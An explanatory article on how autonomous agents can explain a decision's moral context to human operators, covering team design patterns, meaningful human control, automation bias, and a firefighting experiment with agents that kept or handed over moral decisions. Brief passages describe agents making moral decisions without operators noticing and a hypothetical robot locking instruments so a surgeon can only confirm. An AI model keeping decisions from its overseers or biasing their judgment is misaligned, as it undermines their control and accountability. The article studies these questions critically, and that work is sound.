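# Explaining the moral context of a decision to a human operator

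## Why an agent must explain a moral decision to a person

Artificial agents, meaning software systems and robots that act on their own in a task, sometimes reach a choice that a person ought to make. A surveillance drone may have to either profile a stranger or risk letting an attacker pass. For a surgical robot, treating a patient may conflict with what the patient asked for. The person who makes, approves or overrides such a decision is the operator. An operator who has not followed the work closely needs the agent to explain the moral context as well as hand over the controls. The moral context consists of the facts, options, affected people, norms and conflicts of value that bear on whether a choice is right. Research on how to explain it falls between machine ethics, which tries to build moral considerations into machines, and human factors, which studies how people work with technology.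 Most of the reasons for explaining it come from philosophers of responsibility.

*Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot operating on a patient when a complication threatens the patient's welfare. The surgeon interrupts to remedy it, but the robot's data indicate that the remedy could lower the patient's quality of life so far that it conflicts with a decision the patient communicated earlier. Protecting the patient's welfare now conflicts with respecting the patient's autonomy. The robot restates the patient's decision and explains how the available options would reduce quality of life, and the surgeon chooses. Without the explanation, the surgeon would probably have repaired the damage on instinct, which is a good instinct in most operations. The example makes the large assumption that the robot already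 has the patient's wish in a form it can compare with a medical forecast.

The case is still hypothetical, though less so than in 2020. Surgeons then steered surgical robots remotely at every step, and van der Waa and colleagues thought robots were unlikely to perform whole procedures in the foreseeable future. Five years later, a Johns Hopkins University robot completed a gallbladder procedure on eight organs outside the body without human intervention, MedicalBrief reported. A language model planned the steps and a lower-level AI guided the movements, according to Fierce Biotech's *Johns Hopkins’ AI-powered, voice-controlled robot performs autonomous surgery*. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* that surgeons still control operations in hospitals. The Johns Hopkins demonstration involved no patient with wishes about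 quality of life, so it did not address the surgeon's problem.

### Four ways to divide the moral work

Van der Waa and colleagues treat a moral decision as work that a team can share. Someone has to notice that a situation is morally sensitive, someone has to decide, and someone may have to explain. They describe four ways to divide this work, which they call team design patterns.

In the simplest arrangement, the human makes all the moral decisions. The operator monitors both the agent's work and its moral side, and halts the agent when a moral decision comes up. The agent needs no moral competence, only the ability to stop and resume, and it has nothing to explain because the operator has been watching throughout. The weakness of this arrangement is that it depends on the operator's attention. An operator with too many drones loses track of what each is doing and profiles people too often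 or too rarely. An operator with too little to do gets drowsy and fails to step in, so the agent makes the moral decision by default. Van der Waa and colleagues add that the operator may then become an "ethical scapegoat".

Supported decision-making removes half of that load. The operator stops supervising the task and watches only for moral sensitivity, and when the operator steps in, the agent supplies the understanding that the operator now lacks. The agent must be what van der Waa and colleagues call a partial artificial moral agent, a system whose model of human values is good enough to pick out what matters but not to decide. They use the surgeon as an example of this pattern, but the example doesn't fit well. The pattern requires the human to perceive the need for a moral decision, whereas the surgeon interrupts for a medical reason and the robot detects the conflict of values. This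 mismatch points to a difficulty with the pattern, because people who no longer follow the details of a situation are poorly placed to notice when those details make it morally sensitive. They also concede that watching only for moral trouble might be as tiring as watching everything.

In coactive decision-making, the operator is on standby, perhaps busy with something unrelated, until the agent detects a morally sensitive situation and calls. At the handover, the agent passes the decision to the operator, along with any explanation it gives. The agent then stays involved, for instance by ruling out some options or suggesting ones that resemble past good outcomes. A surgeon working with a robot this way would join by remote control and receive an information feed, the robot's reasoning and possibly limits on what the surgeon may choose. This takes time, and the moment for deciding may pass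 before the surgeon is ready.

In the remaining pattern, autonomous decision-making, people state their values beforehand, engineers build them into the agent, and the agent decides alone. No one needs an explanation during the operation because no one is there to use it. In 2020 van der Waa and colleagues judged this pattern impossible to implement effectively, and doubted whether anyone could elicit human values adequately or know when to elicit them again.

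Two of the four patterns depend on an explanation. Under supported decision-making, the agent must explain the moral context "sufficiently" for a human to make moral decisions. Under coactive decision-making, it must do so sufficiently to "involve" a human in a moral decision, which sounds like a lower bar because a person can be involved in a decision without being able to make it. The paper warns that in both patterns the explanation may bias the human. Under supported decision-making, this could happen unintentionally and create a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible. The paper predicts a wider gap under coactive decision-making, since the operator relies on the agent for nearly everything except the final choice. It does not define what would count as sufficient. It treats this as a research problem for human factors researchers, who should work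 out what an unbiased and effective explanation requires, and for machine ethicists, who should work out how an agent can meet those requirements.

### What control requires of the operator

The argument for leaving the choice with the surgeon starts with accountability. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) points out that artificial agents have no legal standing, so a person has to answer for what the team does. That person also needs control over the decision. Few people would say that someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on has control, even though that person is present and has a causal effect.

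The stricter notion is meaningful human control, which began in the debate about autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gave it a philosophical basis by adapting John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of responsibility. On that account, people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. The process does not respond to reasons in a man whose agoraphobia stops him from going out to help someone, even though he sees a good reason to, and it is not her own in a woman whom others have brainwashed. The paper extends the account from one person's mind to a whole system of people, machines and the interfaces between them, and arrives at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

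The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. If those reasons had been different, the system would have behaved differently. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti et al., 2021) compares this to a thermometer, whose mercury moves with the temperature but not with the humidity. Suppose the robot does not tell the surgeon about the patient's earlier decision, and the surgeon has no other way of learning it. The surgeon repairs the damage, and would have done the same if the patient had asked for the opposite. The result may be right, but the surgeon and robot together do not track the patient's wish, because the robot did not explain it.

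Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. Nobody meets both requirements, so a responsibility gap opens. The same split could occur in an operating theatre if an engineer knows that the robot's quality-of-life forecasts are rough but the surgeon takes them as exact.

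These conditions also show why a biased explanation is a problem for responsibility as well as for the patient. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list subliminal persuasion and strong nudging among the influences that stop a decision from being a person's own. A biased explanation is much milder than brainwashing, but it lies on the same scale. The 2020 warning that bias creates a responsibility gap seems a little hasty, though, because responsibility can trace back to the people who designed the explanation, as it can to the designers of a cockpit system that leaves a pilot no way to avoid a collision. A gap opens only if none of the explanation's designers could have foreseen how it would influence its reader.

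A serious objection is that control need not happen during the operation. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes real-time control from prior control, in which people settle the moral question in advance and the machine only carries out their decision. A surgeon could instruct the robot beforehand never to attempt a repair that would breach the patient's limit, and there would be nothing to explain later. Prior control also allows far more time to think, but the earlier people decide, the less they know about the circumstances. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) gives the case of a drone ordered to avoid a village's sacred buildings. Control lapses when the drone comes upon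 a funeral procession no one had foreseen. A surgical complication is often that kind of event, so prior instructions can reduce the number of handovers but probably cannot eliminate them.

To control a system in real time, an operator needs enough time, information and awareness of the situation. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn in their 2023 chapter that a design which denies these makes the human a scapegoat for its faults. Their example is a car that suddenly hands full control to its driver in difficult traffic. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues state more generally that people's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. *Don't blame me* (2026) ties responsibility to knowledge as well as causation, and reports that drone overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable about the situation.

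The law requires less than the philosophers do. Under *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission text as of July 2026), providers of high-risk systems must enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. These requirements all concern the system, so a surgeon overseeing one could do everything on the list and still not know what the patient had said.

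### When people defer to the machine

The same article requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of error. A person makes an error of commission by acting on a wrong suggestion without checking it against other sources, and an error of omission by failing to act because the machine gave no alert. The surgeon could make either error, but omission is more worrying here because a surgeon who expects the robot to flag any conflict with the patient's wishes may stop looking for one.

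The effect can be large even among experts. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were simulated and 12 of the last 40 were wrong, so the figures do not directly apply to a clinic. Training does not remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of instruction on AI diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. One group received unaltered advice, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The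 second group scored 14 percentage points lower, after adjustment.

Both experiments used questions with a right answer that a doctor could in principle check. Whether to repair the damage against the patient's stated limit has no such answer, so a surgeon who has relied too much on the robot may never find out. There is also some direct evidence that machines shift moral choices. *Robots in the moral loop* cites a laboratory study in which people who worked with an industrial robot became more likely to favour the greater good over an inviolable moral rule.

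Explanations do not necessarily prevent automation bias. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies and found that explanations often make a system more acceptable to its users without making their decisions more accurate. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can even strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. Putting more effort into checking the machine's output reduced complacency, so an explanation that gives the surgeon something to verify may help more than one that is merely easy to accept.

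### The explanations that machines already give

Engineers can choose from several types of explanation, and van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues used three of them in their later experiments on medical triage. A confidence explanation shows how sure the agent is, at its simplest by giving how often it was right in similar past situations. It is quick to read and helps people decide whether to rely on the agent. Feature contributions show how much each input, such as the patient's age or blood pressure, affected the agent's output, often as a chart. These charts can expose a bias in the agent, but people interpret them differently, they can create false trust, and they don't show why an input mattered. A contrastive explanation gives the reason the agent chose one option over another. It comes closest to answering an ordinary "why?", provided the agent can tell which alternative the person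 has in mind. That is easy enough in the surgeon's case, because the only options are to repair or to leave alone.

These types all explain an output of the agent. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) draws on a distinction between explaining how a system reached a decision and justifying the decision by giving reasons why it is a good one. The surgeon's need is even further from the usual case, because the robot in the example has recommended nothing and so has no output to explain. The surgeon has to know what the patient decided and how each option would affect the patient's life, and a perfect chart of the robot's inputs could omit both. A consequence explanation, which states the possible good and bad results of each option, seems to fit better. Verhagen (2025) has since compared it with feature contributions in a firefighting task.

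Choosing the right type still does not settle what "sufficiently" means. The surgeon may need only the patient's stated limit and the likely effect of each option, or may also need to know when the patient stated it, in what words, and how reliable the forecast is. If the patient is bleeding, there will be no time for all of that, and the robot must leave some of it out. It must also order and word the rest so that it informs the surgeon's choice without biasing it.

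## What belongs to the moral context of a decision

An agent can choose what to leave out of an explanation only if its designers know what the explanation could include. In 2020, Van der Waa and colleagues treated explaining the moral context as a separate task from the routine part of a handover, in which the agent reports its progress, current threats and opportunities, and other circumstances of the task. They defined the purpose of explaining the moral context, to let others take part in a moral decision, but did not list what the explanation should contain.

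Three older literatures help identify what belongs to the moral context of a decision. Psychologists have studied how people notice that a situation raises a moral issue, management scholars have asked why some issues seem more pressing than others, and Kantian philosophers have asked how anyone knows which features of a situation call for moral attention. None of this work is about artificial agents, and each covers only some of what an operator needs.

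### The parts of a moral context

Together, the three literatures suggest that the moral context of a decision has six parts: the people affected, the options, the likely consequences, the considerations other than consequences, the norms in force, and the conflicts among these.

The people affected include those who would bear a risk and those who would benefit, and some of them may be absent. When a fire crew considers sending a firefighter into a burning building for a victim, the decision affects the victim, the firefighter and anyone else inside whose rescue would have to wait. The surgeon's decision mostly affects the patient, but it also affects a relative who would provide years of care. Whether the relative's interests should count at all against the patient's own decision is a moral question, and an agent that leaves the relative out has in effect decided that they should not.

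The options include doing nothing, which is easy to omit because nobody has to give a command for it. Yet leaving the damage alone may be what the surgeon's patient would want. Other options are waiting, asking someone, or taking a step that keeps the remaining options open. For example, a surgeon might be able to stabilise the patient and postpone the repair.

A forecast of consequences should state how uncertain it is and, separately, whether anyone could undo the result. A 30% chance that a repair will fail is more serious if the failure is permanent than if a second operation could correct it. Two options with the same average outcome can differ greatly in how reversible their results are, and an operator who will have to answer for the result would want to know this.

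Consent, promises, rights, fairness and earlier wishes are different from outcomes. One way to recognise them is to ask whether they would still count if everything turned out well. If the surgeon repairs the damage and the patient recovers fully, against the forecast, the surgeon has still overridden the patient's decision. Some philosophers hold that such considerations ultimately matter only because ignoring them tends to have bad results. An agent does not need to settle that dispute, but it takes a side if it reports only outcomes.

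Norms in force are the laws, professional codes, hospital policies and operating guidelines that apply to the decision. They overlap with consent and rights, which many codes protect, but something is not right just because an institution requires it. The operator needs to know the rule even when there is good reason to break it, because other people will judge the decision against that rule.

Lastly, an agent can state every fact correctly and still leave the operator unaware that two of them conflict. For example, the patient's stated limit and the repair forecast might appear on different screens, and neither is alarming until someone compares them.

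These six parts are kinds of things to look for, and an agent can fill in every one and still miss the fact that matters. *Practical judgment as reflective judgment* (Vaccarino Bremner, 2022) sets out an example from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy in three steps. Causing someone pain is wrong. If the pain is a statutory punishment for a recognised offence, causing it is not wrong. If a court convicted the person unjustly, it is wrong again. Each new fact reverses the moral judgment, and nothing in the earlier facts shows that another is coming. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning*, a prominent position in philosophy is that no code can capture all the relevant considerations.

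### Rest: noticing who, what and what next

The psychologist James Rest divided moral behaviour into sensitivity, judgement, motivation and character. *Taking the First Step Toward a Moral Action* (Jordan, 2007) gives Rest's definition of moral sensitivity as awareness of how one's actions affect others and of the different responses available. *Assessing Ethical Skills* (Narvaez, 2008) describes it as interpreting a situation in terms of who is involved, what actions to take, and what reactions and outcomes might follow. Both definitions cover the people affected, the options and the consequences, but neither mentions promises, consent or rules.

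The more detailed version has the same omission. *A Kantian Approach to Education for Moral Sensitivity* (Formosa, 2021) lists seven skills that make up sensitivity in the later model: reading and expressing emotion, taking other people's perspective, caring by connecting to others, working with differences between people and groups, preventing social bias, generating interpretations and options, and identifying consequences. Only the last two produce something an agent could put directly into an explanation. The others are mostly abilities of the person who receives the explanation, although an agent could help with perspective-taking, for instance by repeating the patient's own words.

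The schemes researchers wrote to score real people cover more than the definition does. In the Dental Ethical Sensitivity Test, which Jordan describes as one of the oldest and most rigorous measures, dental students observe a consultation, take the dentist's role and recommend what to do. Scorers then check whether the student noticed, for example, the patient's competence to make decisions and understanding of their own health. Both bear on consent as much as on outcomes. In a test based on a foster-care dilemma, people likewise get credit for noticing the characters' rights and responsibilities. However, the dental test draws on the profession's code of ethics, so students get credit for spotting what dentists already recognise as an issue.

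A test of television viewers suggests that people can notice some of these parts and miss others. Lind and colleagues showed people a news story about a hit-and-run accident, then interviewed them with open questions that avoided prompting them to think about ethics. According to Jordan, viewers mentioned about 5 of the story's 10 general characteristics, but on average only 3.6 of the 11 ethical issues in the reporting, 1.9 of the 11 consequences and 1.7 of the 6 stakeholders. The viewers had no decision to make and might have thought harder if they had, but the result is a reason not to assume that an operator who knows the facts will work out the moral issues, the consequences and who is affected.

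An explanation could replace some of this noticing by the operator, but not all of what Rest meant by sensitivity, because he thought that moral thinking always involves some feeling. Jordan gives the example of a recall coordinator at Ford in the 1970s, who reviewed reports that Pintos caught fire when hit from behind. The evidence included detailed photographs of a burnt-out car in which several people had died, but he voted against a recall. He later wrote that his concern for human life had faded during his time in the job. He had known who suffered and how, so a fuller account of the moral context might not have changed his vote.

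Noticing the issues also doesn't ensure good judgement about them. Among first-year dental students, scores on the sensitivity test correlated at 0.51 with scores on a standard test of moral judgement. Among third-year students, the correlation was only 0.24 and not statistically significant. If the tests measure what their designers intended, an operator who knows every part of the moral context could still weigh the parts badly.

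### Jones: how much is at stake

Rest's definition gives no way to tell a grave matter from a small one. The management scholar Thomas Jones raised a similar complaint in 1991 about the models of ethical decision-making then in use. As *Putting the Pieces Back Together* recounts, Jones observed that none of them could distinguish releasing a dangerous product from pilfering office supplies. His remedy was to add "characteristics of the moral issue itself", which he called moral intensity and divided into six components:

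- magnitude of consequences, the total harm or benefit to the people affected
- social consensus, the degree to which people agree that the act is good or bad
- probability of effect, how likely the predicted harm or benefit is
- temporal immediacy, how soon it would follow
- proximity, how near the decision-maker feels to the people affected, whether socially, culturally, psychologically or physically
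- concentration of effect, which is higher when an effect of a given size falls on fewer people

The list is useful to an agent's designer because it shows that a forecast such as "the patient may lose mobility" is incomplete without a probability, a degree and a date. But it covers how much an issue matters and leaves out most of its content, including the options, consent, promises and earlier wishes. Social consensus is the item closest to the norms in force, though people may agree on something that the rules forbid. Reversibility is not a separate item, so a temporary injury and a permanent one would differ only in magnitude.

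Another problem with using the list to decide what an explanation should contain is that Jones was trying to account for what people notice and act on, some of which has little to do with what is right. Most people would accept, for example, that a death next year is as bad as a death next week. In the operating theatre, the damage is immediate and visible, while the years of reduced life that the patient wanted to avoid are distant and less certain. An agent that selected its material by moral intensity would therefore push the surgeon towards the repair, even though the patient had set a limit with those later years in mind.

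The components seem to affect whether people recognize a moral issue. Butterfield, Treviño and Weaver gave scenarios to people who gather information about their employers' competitors, and asked them to list the important issues. Jordan reports that participants were more likely to mention an ethical or legal issue when the consequences were larger and when they perceived more agreement about the act. Describing the scenario with words such as "integrity" and "misrepresentation" had no significant effect overall. Jordan suspects that a few moral words were too weak a prompt, which is plausible. Even so, an agent that only labels a decision as an ethical one should not expect the label to help the operator much in recognizing the moral issue.

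### Herman: which features call for attention

Barbara Herman, a philosopher who works on Kant, is mainly concerned with the considerations that Rest's definition and Jones's components omit. Kant's best-known test of an action is whether the principle behind it could be a law for everyone. Applying the test requires a description of the action, which the test does not supply. Vaccarino Bremner gives an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man puts poison into the water supply of a house full of Nazis. He is moving his arm, operating a pump, replenishing the water supply and poisoning the inhabitants. All four descriptions are true, and the result of the test depends on which one he uses. "Repairing the damage" and "overriding the patient's decision" could likewise both be true of what the surgeon is about to do. So an agent that lists the options has already selected some of the moral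 context by naming them.

Herman's solution is that people learn "rules of moral salience" as part of a moral education. These rules "structure an agent's perception of his situation" (quoted in Formosa) and pick out the elements that need moral attention. A person who has learned them notices that a statement would be a lie or that an action would break a promise. The rules are "not themselves moral rules", because they mark a feature as relevant but don't determine what to do about it.

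This arrangement suits an artificial agent meant to inform an operator, not to decide. Its designers could give it a list of such features (a refusal of treatment, a promise, a risk to someone who has not agreed to it) and have it report any that it finds. Of the three approaches, this one deals best with considerations that are not consequences, but it does not provide probabilities, generate options, or indicate how much any feature matters in the case at hand.

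An obvious objection is that no list can include everything that might matter morally. Tsu (2020) points out in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?* that almost anything can become morally relevant. The colour of a man's shoelaces normally does not matter, but it does if he has promised his girlfriend to wear yellow ones. A finite set of rules about lying, stealing and helping others will not mention shoelaces. Herman could reply that the rule about promises covers them. Tsu answers that a person who takes promises seriously can still fail to notice the shoelaces at the end of a tiring day, so having the rule does not guarantee noticing what it applies to.

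Herman's reply works better for a machine than for a person, because a program can check every option against every recorded promise or wish without getting tired. But people record their wishes in ordinary language. If a patient has said that life would not be worth living if they could not talk to their grandchildren, the agent has to recognise that a forecast of damage to the speech centres falls under that wish, and a rule that stated wishes are salient would not be enough for this.

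Formosa also objects that Herman's rules narrow the scope of moral sensitivity, and that Herman relies too heavily on rules people can formulate beforehand and gives too little weight to emotion and communication with others. Communication is important in practice because some of what matters in a decision is not recorded anywhere and emerges only when someone asks the person concerned.

A list of rules also reflects the outlook of whoever wrote it. Vaccarino Bremner stresses that Herman's rules depend on culture and education. Herman (1997) acknowledges this danger in *Moral Literacy*, observing that people grow up into the values of their society and that some of those values come from unjust institutions. If a hospital has never regarded a missing interpreter as a problem for consent, its engineers are unlikely to write a rule that flags one. In the same lectures, Herman defines moral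 literacy as a learned capacity to acquire and use moral knowledge, and contrasts it with possession of facts. Someone who can date the great operas but cannot hear the difference between Mozart and Verdi is not musically literate. Similarly, an agent can give an operator morally relevant facts, but the operator must be able to recognize their moral significance.

### Knowing the situation

Few researchers have tested explanations of this kind on people. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) did so in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, using two simulated firefighting tasks modelled on the Rotterdam Fire Brigade's work with its firefighting robot. In each task, a participant and an artificial agent searched 14 offices for victims while a clock counted down the 150 minutes until the building would collapse. Each minute in the game lasted six seconds.

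The team had to make four kinds of decision: whether to keep searching for victims or switch to fighting the fire, whether to extinguish a fire or evacuate mildly injured victims first, whether to send in firefighters to find the source of the fire, and whether to send them in to rescue someone critically injured. Throughout, the screen showed the time until collapse, the temperature, the number of victims, the speed of the smoke, the location of the fire source, and the distance between a victim and that source.

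A participant who keeps track of these facts has what human factors researchers call situation awareness, which means perceiving what is going on, understanding it, and projecting how it will develop. Verhagen and colleagues measured it by pausing each task twice and asking multiple-choice questions. Some questions were factual, such as how many victims the team had rescued. Others asked for a decision, such as what to do about a critically injured victim when smoke is moving quickly and the temperature has nearly reached the safety threshold. The task's guidelines determine the correct answer to that question, and a participant could get it right without considering the firefighter who would go in.

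Moral context draws on many of the same facts as situation awareness, since nobody can judge the risk to the firefighter without knowing the temperature. But a fact belongs to situation awareness if it helps someone carry out the task, and to the moral context if it bears on whether a choice is right. The patient's earlier decision does not affect where the surgeon should cut or how fast the patient is bleeding, so a surgeon could pass any test of situation awareness about the operation without knowing about that decision.

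### A single score of moral sensitivity

To decide when to involve the participant, the agents in the experiment calculated how morally sensitive each decision was. Verhagen and colleagues first asked expert firefighters which features were important. The researchers then described versions of the four decisions to 54 people, who rated how morally sensitive each version was from 0 (not at all) to 6 (extremely). From 1,153 data points, they fitted a linear regression for each decision, a formula that adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each feature.

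For sending in a firefighter to rescue a critically injured victim, the formula is

M = 6.47 − 0.050R − 1.91T − 0.48D

M is the predicted moral sensitivity and R is the number of minutes until the building collapses. T is 1 if the temperature is below the safety threshold and 0 if it is above. D is 1 if the victim is close to the fire source and 0 if far away. Suppose 30 minutes remain, the temperature is above the threshold and the fire source is far away. Then M = 6.47 − (0.050 × 30) = 4.97.

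Each participant worked with two agents that differed only in the value of M above which they handed over a decision. This was 3.5 for the less autonomous agent and 5.0 for the more autonomous one. At an M of 4.97, the less autonomous agent would pass the rescue decision to the participant, while the more autonomous one would make it alone. One game minute later, M rises to 5.02 and both agents would hand over the decision. If the temperature were below the threshold, M could never exceed 4.56, so the more autonomous agent would keep the decision even if the building were about to collapse.

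The thresholds came from another question in the same survey, about how comfortable people would feel if the agent made the decision. People went from comfortable to uncomfortable at a predicted sensitivity of about 4.2, and Verhagen and colleagues chose one threshold below that point and one above it. They acknowledge that 4.2 is subjective, since no one can establish the correct moment for handing over.

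The other three formulas work in the same way:

| Decision | Predicted moral sensitivity (M) |
|---|---|
| Keep searching or switch to fighting the fire | 0.37, plus 3.74 if the number of victims is unknown, 4.63 if there is one or 4.65 if there are several, plus 0.002R, plus 0.39 if nobody has found the fire source |
| Extinguish or evacuate first | 2.20, plus 0.31 for each victim, minus 0.41 if smoke spreads at normal speed or 2.22 if slowly, plus 1.73 if nobody has found the fire source |
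| Send in firefighters to find the source | 3.58, plus 2.27 if it is unclear whether there are victims, 3.76 if there is one or 3.26 if there are several, minus 0.020R, minus 0.61 if the temperature is above the threshold or 1.48 if below |

A score of this kind can serve as an alarm, but it cannot replace the moral context. For the choice between extinguishing and evacuating, with three victims, fast smoke and an unknown fire source, M is 2.20 + 0.93 + 1.73 = 4.86, almost the same as for the rescue. An operator could not tell from the scores alone that the first decision is about the order in which a robot does two jobs, while the second is about risking a firefighter's life for someone else's.

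The number may not measure how much is at stake. In the formula for finding the fire source, one victim adds more to the score than several do, and a temperature above the safety threshold gives a lower score than one close to it. People may have rated a decision as less sensitive when the danger was so great that the answer seemed obvious. If so, their ratings reflect both how serious a decision is and how difficult it is, and an agent that relied on them might make a grave decision itself because most people found it easy.

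### Explaining the score or explaining the stakes

When the agents allocated a decision to themselves or to the participant, they explained it in one of three ways. Every version described the situation, the two options, who would decide and the predicted moral sensitivity. One group of participants received only this information.

A second group also saw a chart of feature contributions, which started from the average sensitivity and showed how far each feature had moved the score up or down. In the rescue example, it would show how much the high temperature and the short time until collapse had contributed to the score of 4.97. The chart explains the agent's own reasoning for keeping the decision or passing it on, and a participant could use it to check whether the agent was allocating decisions sensibly. But the participant has to decide whether someone should go into the building, and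 the reasons for and against that differ from those behind the score.

The moral context and the robot's reasoning sometimes overlap. If the robot discarded an option before the surgeon joined, or based its forecast on a few similar patients, that affects what the surgeon can reasonably believe about the options. That part of the robot's reasoning belongs in the moral context, and the rest can be left out.

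The third group received a consequence explanation for both options. Of the six parts of moral context, this covers the options and the consequences, and it includes the people affected only to the extent that something might happen to them. Verhagen and colleagues wrote these explanations by hand before the study, using their knowledge of how the tasks worked. The experiment can therefore show how people respond to a good list of consequences, but not whether an agent could produce one in a real fire, where nobody has designed the events in advance.

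Verhagen and colleagues expected this type to support moral awareness best because it "closely aligns with utilitarianism", the theory that the right action is the one with the best overall results. This is an odd reason to prefer it, because participants who thought that a firefighter's consent or a fair order of rescue mattered in its own right would have found nothing about either in the explanation. The researchers did balance the three groups for how utilitarian the participants were, so differences in moral outlook between the groups are unlikely to explain the results.

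### What the participants did

Each of the 72 participants did one task with each agent and saw the same type of explanation in both tasks. They could overrule an allocation at any time by taking a decision back from the agent or giving one to it. Verhagen and colleagues registered their hypotheses beforehand and varied the order of the tasks and agents.

Participants who saw consequences overruled the agents' allocations more often than those who saw feature contributions or no additional information, mostly by taking decisions back for themselves. Both differences were statistically significant, but the association between type of explanation and behaviour was small (Cramér's V = 0.086, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one).

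With the more autonomous agent, participants who saw consequences took back a growing share of decisions once the predicted sensitivity passed 4.1, while the share stayed flat in the other two groups. This is some evidence that the explanation helped participants pick out the serious decisions, because if a list of possible harms had only made them nervous, they might have taken back decisions of every kind. The evidence comes from inspecting a graph, not from a statistical test, and some points on the graph rest on as few as 12 observations.

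Interviews with 22 participants only weakly support the idea that seeing consequences made people feel more responsible. Five participants who had seen consequences gave human control and responsibility as a reason for taking decisions back, compared with four who had seen feature contributions and none who had received no additional information. The difference between those who saw consequences and those who received no additional information is suggestive, but the consequences and feature contributions groups hardly differ.

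The type of explanation had no significant effect on trust in the agents or on the composite measure that Verhagen and colleagues designed to capture meaningful human control as a whole. They used the lowest of five scores as the composite, on the principle that control is only as good as its weakest element. The five scores covered how much control participants felt they had exerted, their awareness of the situation, their understanding of the agent, how appropriately they intervened, and how far they understood their own moral responsibility.

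That rule makes an improvement hard to detect. If a participant scores 0.45 for understanding the agent and 0.55 for appropriate interventions, a better explanation could raise the second score to 0.9 and the composite would still be 0.45. Understanding of the agent was the lowest score most often, in 39% of cases. Inappropriate intervention was the limiting factor in only 4% of cases among participants who saw consequences, compared with 10% among those who saw feature contributions and 16% among those who saw no additional information. For participants who saw consequences, the limiting factor was more often the feeling of control, which the survey assessed with questions about time pressure and uncomfortable decisions, among others. An operator who takes a moral decision seriously may well feel uncomfortable about it, and it seems doubtful that this should count as a loss of control. The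 result shows only that the explanations did not detectably raise the lowest of five quite different scores, so explaining consequences may still affect control.

The agents' autonomy had clearer effects than their explanations. The less autonomous agent gave 71% of decisions to the participants and the more autonomous one gave 19%. Moral trust, agreement with the allocations and the composite control score were higher for the less autonomous agent, though the average control scores were close, at 51% and 47%. Participants took back only about 27% of the decisions that the more autonomous agent kept at sensitivities of 4.2 or above, so the ability to intervene did not make up for the agent seldom handing decisions over.

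Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people prefer more involvement to more agent autonomy. The evidence for a stated preference is weaker than that suggests, because only 53% of the 72 participants noticed any difference between the agents. Of those, 58% preferred the less autonomous one, or about 22 people. It is also a little worrying that nearly half of the participants did not notice that one agent was making most of the moral decisions without them.

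People who take back a decision do not necessarily make it well. Type of explanation had no significant effect on how many victims participants rescued, and most participants rescued all of them. The simulated firefighters turned back whenever conditions were too dangerous, so participants could not send one to their death. Participants risked only a worse result in a game, and they might have been less eager to take over, or more eager, if a mistake could have killed someone.

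Firefighters helped build the formulas, but the researchers recruited participants from their university and personal contacts. Of the 72 participants, 67 had at least a bachelor's degree and 68 were under 35. Experienced incident commanders already know what can go wrong when a crew enters a burning building, so they might learn little from a list of consequences. They might gain more from facts they cannot know from experience, such as a victim's request that rescuers reach a child first. No group in the experiment received that kind of explanation, so the results do not show how operators would respond to a promise, a refusal or an earlier wish.

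## Judging for oneself and merely agreeing

Suppose two surgeons receive the same message from the robot, that the repair would probably leave the patient with a quality of life below the limit the patient set. Both leave the damage alone. Dr A compares the patient's decision with the forecast, considers whether the patient could have had this kind of complication in mind, and concludes that the decision should stand. Dr B reads the message as an instruction not to repair. Dr B has not made a moral decision, even though the logs of the two operations would be identical.

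Dr A has exercised genuine judgement, which means reaching a decision by weighing the moral reasons when one could have decided differently. Dr A need not have been undecided, as long as another option was open and Dr A would have taken it if the reasons had been different enough. Dr B has given assent, which means approving what the agent proposes (or seems to propose) without weighing the reasons. An operator who weighs the reasons and then agrees with the agent has still judged, so a high rate of agreement does not by itself show that operators are merely assenting.

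Operators who defer to an agent accept its verdict because they believe it is better placed to judge, much as a surgeon might follow the advice of a hospital ethics committee. This can be a sensible basis for agreeing, whereas operators who approve out of habit or hurry have no particular grounds for thinking that the agent is right. A separate problem arises when the operator has only one real option. If a robot has locked its instruments and the surgeon can only press "confirm", the surgeon may weigh every reason carefully and still decide nothing.

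### The argument from responsibility to reasons

Why should an agent help its operator to judge, if the operator could simply defer? The main argument starts from responsibility:

1. A person is responsible for a decision only if they know, or could know, what they are doing.
2. For a moral decision, this means grasping the reasons for and against it, and not only the verdict.
3. The operator often has no access to those reasons except through the agent.
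4. So if the operator is to be responsible, the agent must often convey the reasons.

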